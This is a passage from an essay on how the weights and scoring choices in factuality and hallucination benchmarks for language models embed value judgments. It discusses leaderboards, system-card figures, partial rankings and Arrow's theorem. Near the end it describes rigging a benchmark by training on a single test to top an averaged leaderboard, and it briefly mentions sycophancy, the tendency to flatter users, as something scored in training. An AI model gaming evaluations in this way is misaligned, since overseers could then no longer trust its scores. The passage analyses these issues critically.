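Kitcher's account allows for a more modest kind of objectivity, because importance relative to a goal is often a factual matter. Two hospitals that want to prevent deaths can investigate which errors kill patients, and should end up with similar weights. A hospital and a film archive have different goals, so more evidence won't make their weights more similar. Facts we want to know purely out of curiosity are also hard to weigh. The philosopher John Dupré points out that whether an electron's charge is positive or negative matters only to our cognitive interests, and it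 is hard to see how to compare the value of knowing that with the value of avoiding an overdose.

Even people who agree that doses matter more than films may not know whether they matter three times as much or thirty. In the example with 1,000 questions, the ranking changed when a dose error counted as four times as bad as a film error. An objective order of importance wouldn't settle such cases, because the score depends on how much worse one error is than another.

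### From the paper to the headline

It is mostly unfair to accuse designers of hiding their value judgments in the papers that introduce benchmarks. Jackson and colleagues give their reasons for choosing domains by wages, explain the penalty for errors and list the English-only questions as a limitation. Wu and colleagues publish NOHARM's weights and explain how they chose them. Min and colleagues say that they treat every atomic fact as equally important.

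Much of this information gets lost as a result travels. The results of *AA-Omniscience* and its revised version have appeared in several places.

| Where the result appears | What a reader learns about the choices |
|---|---|
| The original paper | The reasons for the domains, the formulas, the penalty and the limitations |
| The leaderboard | Three separate measures, and a note about the change of version |
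| The Intelligence Index | One figure that combines nine evaluations |
| News coverage | In one article, that a model is the least likely to hallucinate; in another, a rate with the wrong denominator |

A handful of examples can't show how common this is, and some coverage, such as Voss's, is more careful. The company also explains which evaluations go into its index, but people who look only at the final figure don't see those choices.

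Even so, a single score can change how people think. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses the term "normative smuggling" for cases in which a language model interprets a term with several legitimate meanings, such as a "qualified" job candidate, and its criteria replace the user's own while the result looks neutral. The paper is about models' answers, but the word "accurate" at the top of a leaderboard can have a similar effect on a reader who would weigh mistakes differently. "Smuggling" would be too strong a word, though, for a leaderboard that publishes its formula.

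They also draw on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's account of "value capture". Before rankings of American law schools became dominant, applicants read about schools' missions, visited campuses, and worked out what they wanted from a legal education. Once there was a standard ranking, they could rely on it without asking what "best" meant to them. A company that picks the model at the top of an index may skip the same question.

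The names of measures can hide choices too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses "thick" concepts, which both describe and evaluate, as in "dangerous technology". "Hallucination rate" is similar, because it is a count of wrong answers divided by another count but sounds like a judgment about how far a model can be trusted.

Some weights are hard to see even when a paper fully discloses its method. The SimpleQA paper explains its rule for filtering questions, but readers have to calculate how little weight the rule leaves to facts that models nearly always get right. Min and colleagues' averaging method gives extra weight to claims in short biographies, but they may never have judged that those claims matter more, so the paper may have no value judgment to disclose. Rudner thought that making value decisions "unconsciously, haphazardly" left an essential part of scientific method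 out of control, and that scientists should instead be precise about the value judgments they make and those they might have made.

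## Can the value judgments be removed or made visible?

The easiest way to avoid choosing weights is not to combine the results. An evaluator can publish one score for questions about film and another for questions about drug doses, count serious and trivial errors separately, and let readers look at the figures that concern them.

### Separate scores

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document released with the model, takes this approach. OpenAI used a grading model with web access to check answers to prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations for major and minor factual errors. The document's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives three figures for each model.

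| | Claims that were wrong | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (reasoning version) | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 (fast version) | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

o3 got a slightly smaller share of its claims wrong than GPT-4o did, but more of o3's responses contained a major error. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. The difference between o3 and the reasoning version of GPT-5 is clearer. GPT-5 was wrong about a third as often but gave, on average, half a correct claim fewer per response. Anyone who wanted to combine the columns into one score would have to decide how many correct claims make up for a wrong one.

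Someone still had to decide which errors were major. When OpenAI checked the grader against people, they agreed on whether a claim was true 75% of the time, but the check didn't cover how serious the errors were.

Each figure is also still an average. For a later model, GPT-5.2, OpenAI broke the results down by subject. According to Gend's *GPT-5.2 System Card Explained*, under 1% of claims were wrong in areas such as tax, law and current events when the model could browse the web. A tax adviser will find the tax figure more useful than an overall one, but it gives a wrong filing deadline the same weight as a wrong date for an old budget. The evaluator could split the scores further, but eventually each would be based on too few questions, as with the 14 public questions per topic in *AA-Omniscience*.

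### Questions from real conversations

Even if evaluators draw questions from real use, they must still choose whether to weight them by how often they are asked or by how much harm a wrong answer could do. The details of the sampling also matter a lot.

OpenAI's recent factuality tests don't use a representative sample. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error. OpenAI warns that it expects much higher error rates on these conversations than in ordinary use. The sample also leaves out errors that nobody noticed. People can easily spot a mistake about their own employer, but a patient who doesn't know the right dose won't report a wrong one. Because the conversations were selected for earlier models' mistakes, the test may also make a new model look better than it should in comparison with those models,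 much as filtering for difficulty does.

The choice of sample can change how large an improvement looks. Claimer's *Public evidence library* records two figures that OpenAI gave for GPT-5.5 Instant. The model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than its predecessor on high-stakes prompts about medicine, law and finance, but only 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on conversations that users had flagged. Both figures can be correct, so a headline writer has to choose which one to report.

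OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a method that comes closer to ordinary use. OpenAI takes a random sample of past conversations and has the new model rewrite the last reply. It uses the results to forecast banned content and misbehaviour, including fabricated facts, although it says the grader for fabricated facts is less precise. The sample covers only users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models, and it excludes conversations with images or other media. People who discuss confidential legal or medical matters may be more likely to opt out, and their questions would then have too little weight.

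Outsiders can't check a test built from private conversations, so they depend on what the company discloses. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reports that the hallucination rate in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra changed from 4.2% to 2% and back in little more than a day. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version and test setup. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card didn't even give the number of test items. That number would help a reader judge the change, because a rate of 4.2% has a margin of error of about 1.8 points with 500 independent items and about 0.6 points with 5,000.

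### Letting users or a panel decide

An evaluator could publish the score for each topic and let readers set the weights to suit their own purposes, for instance with sliders on a web page. A hospital could then give questions about drug doses 80% of the weight, and a film archive could give them none. The evaluator would still choose which topics get a slider, how to score "I don't know" and the starting weights, which many readers will probably leave unchanged.

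Sliders would not help readers much unless they also know what the scores mean. Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026), in *From Values to Benchmarks*, interviewed 18 people at the City of Amsterdam, including data scientists, managers and policymakers, while developing a way to choose language models for Dutch government work. Even the technical staff struggled to connect a benchmark score with their own tasks. Some said that seeing raw scores would make them more likely to simply pick the model with the highest one.

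The project took its values mainly from an advisory board of nine city employees, including AI project managers, a diversity officer and a sustainability officer. Seven of them rated ten values from 1 to 5. Six gave inclusion the top rating, and five gave factuality the top rating. The researchers put similar questions to users of the city's internal chatbot, and 429 replied. The users rated quality and factuality far above the other values, and rated inclusion and sustainability much lower than the board had.

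Samson and colleagues suggest that the users may not yet be aware of the wider risks, but say they didn't investigate this. It is at least as plausible that a board with a diversity officer and a sustainability officer cares more than most people about diversity and sustainability. The researchers mainly followed the board, and recommend giving users' views more emphasis next time. With a panel, people can see who chose the values and can object, but someone has to choose the panel, and here that choice affected the result.

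Experts don't always agree even on more factual questions. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) scores benchmarks on how well they guard against misleading their users. The weights are experts' estimates of how severe each of 57 possible failures would be, and the researchers plan to let a wider community revise them. When five of the researchers separately scored the same benchmark, their agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.53, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They were judging whether particular precautions were in place, which is a more factual question than how severe a failure would be.

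### What the Dutch project found

The Amsterdam board also changed what the project measured. Its members said they could accept a model failing to answer, as long as it was honest about its limits. The researchers therefore separated honesty from factuality. They used "honesty" to mean that a model admits what it can't answer, whereas *MASK* tested whether models contradict their own beliefs.

The factuality score is the average score on three tests translated into Dutch, one of them *TruthfulQA*. To measure honesty, the researchers collected 530 Dutch prompts that a model should not simply answer, for example because they contain a false premise or ask about something too recent. The honesty score is the share of these prompts on which the model acknowledged the problem.

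Of the more than 30 models, GPT-5 had the highest factuality score (0.76) and the lowest honesty score (0.14). Two recent models from the French company Mistral scored 0.75 and 0.71 on factuality but only 0.21 on honesty. The older GPT-4o scored 0.43 on honesty, and Mistral Small 24B scored 0.41. Across all the models, though, higher factuality scores tended to come with slightly higher honesty scores. The researchers also turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning or reduced it as far as possible, which may have hurt GPT-5's performance in particular.

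No model was best on everything, and the project's public overview shows factuality, honesty, bias, energy use, cost and openness about training data separately. The overview still uses some weights, since each of the three factuality tests counts for a third of the factuality score. It also converts the factuality and honesty scores into five levels, so a tiny difference near a boundary can look like a full level. Samson and colleagues acknowledge the risk of oversimplifying and recommend using the overview to draw up a shortlist.

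### How far can the weights move?

An evaluator who does combine scores can show how much the result depends on the weights. This is called sensitivity analysis. In the example of film trivia and drug doses, model A scores 1 on trivia and 0 on doses, and model B scores 0.625 and 1. If trivia has a share w of the weight, then

A's score = w

B's score = 0.625w + (1 − w) = 1 − 0.375w

A leads when w, the weight on trivia, satisfies w > 1 − 0.375w, which means w > 1 ÷ 1.375, or about 73%. A reader can use this result without settling on an exact weight, because B is the better choice for anyone who would give trivia less than 73%.

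The same calculation works on published results. HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, tends to reward long replies because they have more chances to satisfy its criteria, so OpenAI also reports a score that subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter replies. The figures below come from the GPT-5.6 card.

| | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
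|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in characters | 4,222 | 2,313 | 1,764 |
| Score without the adjustment | 64.2 | 58.4 | 55.6 |
| Score with the adjustment | 50.9 | 56.5 | 57.0 |

Of the eight models OpenAI lists, GPT-5.1 has the highest unadjusted score and the lowest adjusted score. The penalty of 2.99 points is only just large enough to move GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of GPT-5.5, since the two would tie at about 2.55 points. There are good reasons to penalize length, but the size of the penalty depends on a value judgment about how much a reader's time is worth. Because OpenAI publishes the formula, the lengths and both scores, anyone can see how that judgment affects the ranking.

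When a test covers many topics, an evaluator can ask how much of it they would have to remove before the leader lost its lead. Oh (2026), in *Position*, calls the smallest such share the breakdown point. In the ten-question example, A got eight right, including three trivia questions that B missed, and B got seven. Removing one of those three leaves the models tied at seven out of nine, so the breakdown point is 10%. Oh treats a lead as fragile if its breakdown point is 20% or less.

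Oh applied this test to the top models on ten public leaderboards, along with two others. The leader passes one if it wins on more than 60% of the tasks, and the other if its average lead is more than a fifth of the typical variation in that lead from task to task. In more than half of the comparisons, the model with the better average failed at least one of the three tests.

The result supports Oh's conclusion that a better average is weak evidence that a model is better on most tasks or would stay ahead on a slightly different test. It doesn't show that half of these rankings are wrong, because failing one test out of three is fairly easy and the breakdown point assumes that someone removes exactly the tasks that favour the leader.

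### Ranking only some pairs

The natural next step is to rank one model above another only if it leads under every weighting that someone could reasonably hold. Suppose model A scores aₖ on topic k, B scores bₖ, and the topic has weight wₖ. Then A ranks above B if

Σ wₖ(aₖ − bₖ) > 0 for every set of weights in the stated range

If neither model leads throughout the range of weightings, the pair stays unranked. The result is a partial ranking. When the range comes from limits on each topic's share, only the most extreme weightings need checking, because a model that leads at all of them also leads at every weighting in between.

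Suppose a third model, C, gets half the trivia questions and half the dose questions right, and trivia can have between 60% and 80% of the weight.

| | Trivia has 60% | Trivia has 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Model B | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Model C | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A and B both rank above C, but neither ranks above the other. If the upper limit were 70%, B would also rank above A.

Choosing the range is a value judgment too, and a company whose model ranks lower would benefit from a wide range. But people can often agree on a range when they can't agree on a single figure. Someone who would weight trivia at 60% and someone who would weight it at 70% can both accept that B is better than A.

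Allowing every possible weighting means that some models can't be ranked against each other, because one model ranks above another only if it does at least as well on every topic. If two models are evenly matched and each topic is like a separate coin toss, the chance that one of them leads on all ten topics is 1 in 512. Real models that are good at one subject tend to be good at others, so more pairs can be ranked than this suggests, but the pairs that can't be ranked will often be the top models that buyers most want to compare.

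Two models can also be unranked without being equal. A slightly improved version of B would rank above the old version, yet both could still be unranked against A. So a leaderboard can't simply list unranked models as ties, and a buyer choosing between A and B still needs their own reason to prefer one.

### Benchmarks as elections

Perhaps a better rule for combining tests could do without weights. One could count how many tests each model wins, as in an election where the tests are the voters. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, use this comparison to apply a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved about voting. If there are at least three models and several tests, no rule that uses only each test's ranking can meet all of these conditions:

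- It gives a consistent overall ranking whatever the tests' rankings are.
- If every test ranks A above B, so does the overall ranking.
- No single test always decides the result.
- Whether A ranks above B depends only on how the tests rank those two models.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found the problem in real results from MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects. On formal logic, three measures ranked three older models like this:

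| | Accuracy | Speed | Short answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Second | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Third | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. A majority vote among the measures therefore produces a cycle with no overall winner. The researchers searched sets of three models and three measures and found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

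Averaging each model's rank avoids circular rankings but breaks the last of Arrow's conditions. On world history, Claude 3 Opus ranked above GPT-3.5 until the researchers added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all fifteen models already there. GPT-3.5 then moved ahead, although neither model had changed. The researchers found such reversals in 44 subjects.

A sensible ranking may still be possible despite the theorem, because real tests don't produce every possible pattern of results. Gordienko and colleagues show that majority voting works if the models can be placed in a line so that each measure ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it. This held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they tried, or about 41%. Evaluators can check for such an ordering before choosing a rule. But they would still need to justify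 weighting every measure equally, as majority voting does, because speed and brevity together can then outvote accuracy.

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to ordinary averages, because they use the size of each lead as well as the order. But averages depend on the weights given to the tests. Zhang and Hardt measured this dependence by calculating how the ranking would change if part of each test's answer key were random. Randomizing part of a test's answer key shrinks the gaps between models on that test, so it works like lowering the test's weight. They searched for the amounts of randomness across the tests that would change the ranking most. Among 100 models on OpenLLM, a leaderboard with six tests, at least one model could move by about 45 places, even when no test could have more than twice the weight of another.

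The ranking in *GENEB* was much more stable, but that paper compared the whole ranking under two ordinary weightings. Zhang and Hardt instead looked for the most disruptive weighting and recorded the model that moved furthest. They also found that rankings were more sensitive when the tests disagreed more.

Adding more tests of the same kind doesn't help much. It reduces the effect of luck but doesn't settle which questions matter. When Oh used anywhere from 7 to all 57 of MMLU's subjects, about the same share of comparisons failed. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates that, for the AI agents it covers, even an infinite number of similar tasks would improve the reliability of the ranking by at most 0.10.

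Some benchmarks are so repetitive that the weights given to their tasks hardly matter. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce the ranking of 16 systems using a few well-chosen tasks from each benchmark. The correlation with the full ranking was 0.99 on one benchmark but only 0.75 on another. Reporting a single score loses little information on the first benchmark and more on the second.

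### When one number is needed

The most familiar reason to keep a single score is that it makes models easier to compare. Few people will read forty topic scores for each of thirty models, and the Amsterdam staff found existing leaderboards overwhelming. A single score works well when its component scores rank the models in mostly the same order, since any sensible weights then give nearly the same overall ranking. When the component rankings differ, readers can't tell from the single score that a different weighting would have put another model first. One extra line could show this by giving the range of weights under which the leader stays ahead.

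A buyer who has to choose one model can do so without a single score based on someone else's weights. A hospital could reject every model whose advice risks severe harm in more than 5% of test cases, then buy the cheapest of the rest. This rule contains value judgments, but they are the hospital's own, and it can defend them to its patients. If a public body needs to score competing bids, it can publish its weights before it sees the bids, so that nobody can adjust the weights to suit a favoured supplier.

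The strongest argument that the value judgments can't be removed comes from training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out responses and training makes those with a higher reward more likely, so each response needs a single number. For example, OpenAI scored GPT-5's responses for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user, and used the score as a reward. A developer who also wants accuracy and brevity has to decide how much of one to give up for another. Separate scores and partial rankings can't replace that decision, because training has to favour one response over another even when people wouldn't rank either one higher.

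But the reward can differ from the published score, and there is a good reason to keep them separate. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) defines a benchmark's robustness as the smallest number of its datasets that a developer must train on to reach the top. Suppose a model trails the leader by 2 points on the average of ten equally weighted tests. If training on one test adds 25 points to its score there, its average rises by 2.5 points and it takes first place, though it may be no better at anything else. A developer can use one set of scoring weights to train a model, but outsiders need questions it wasn't trained on to tell whether it has improved.
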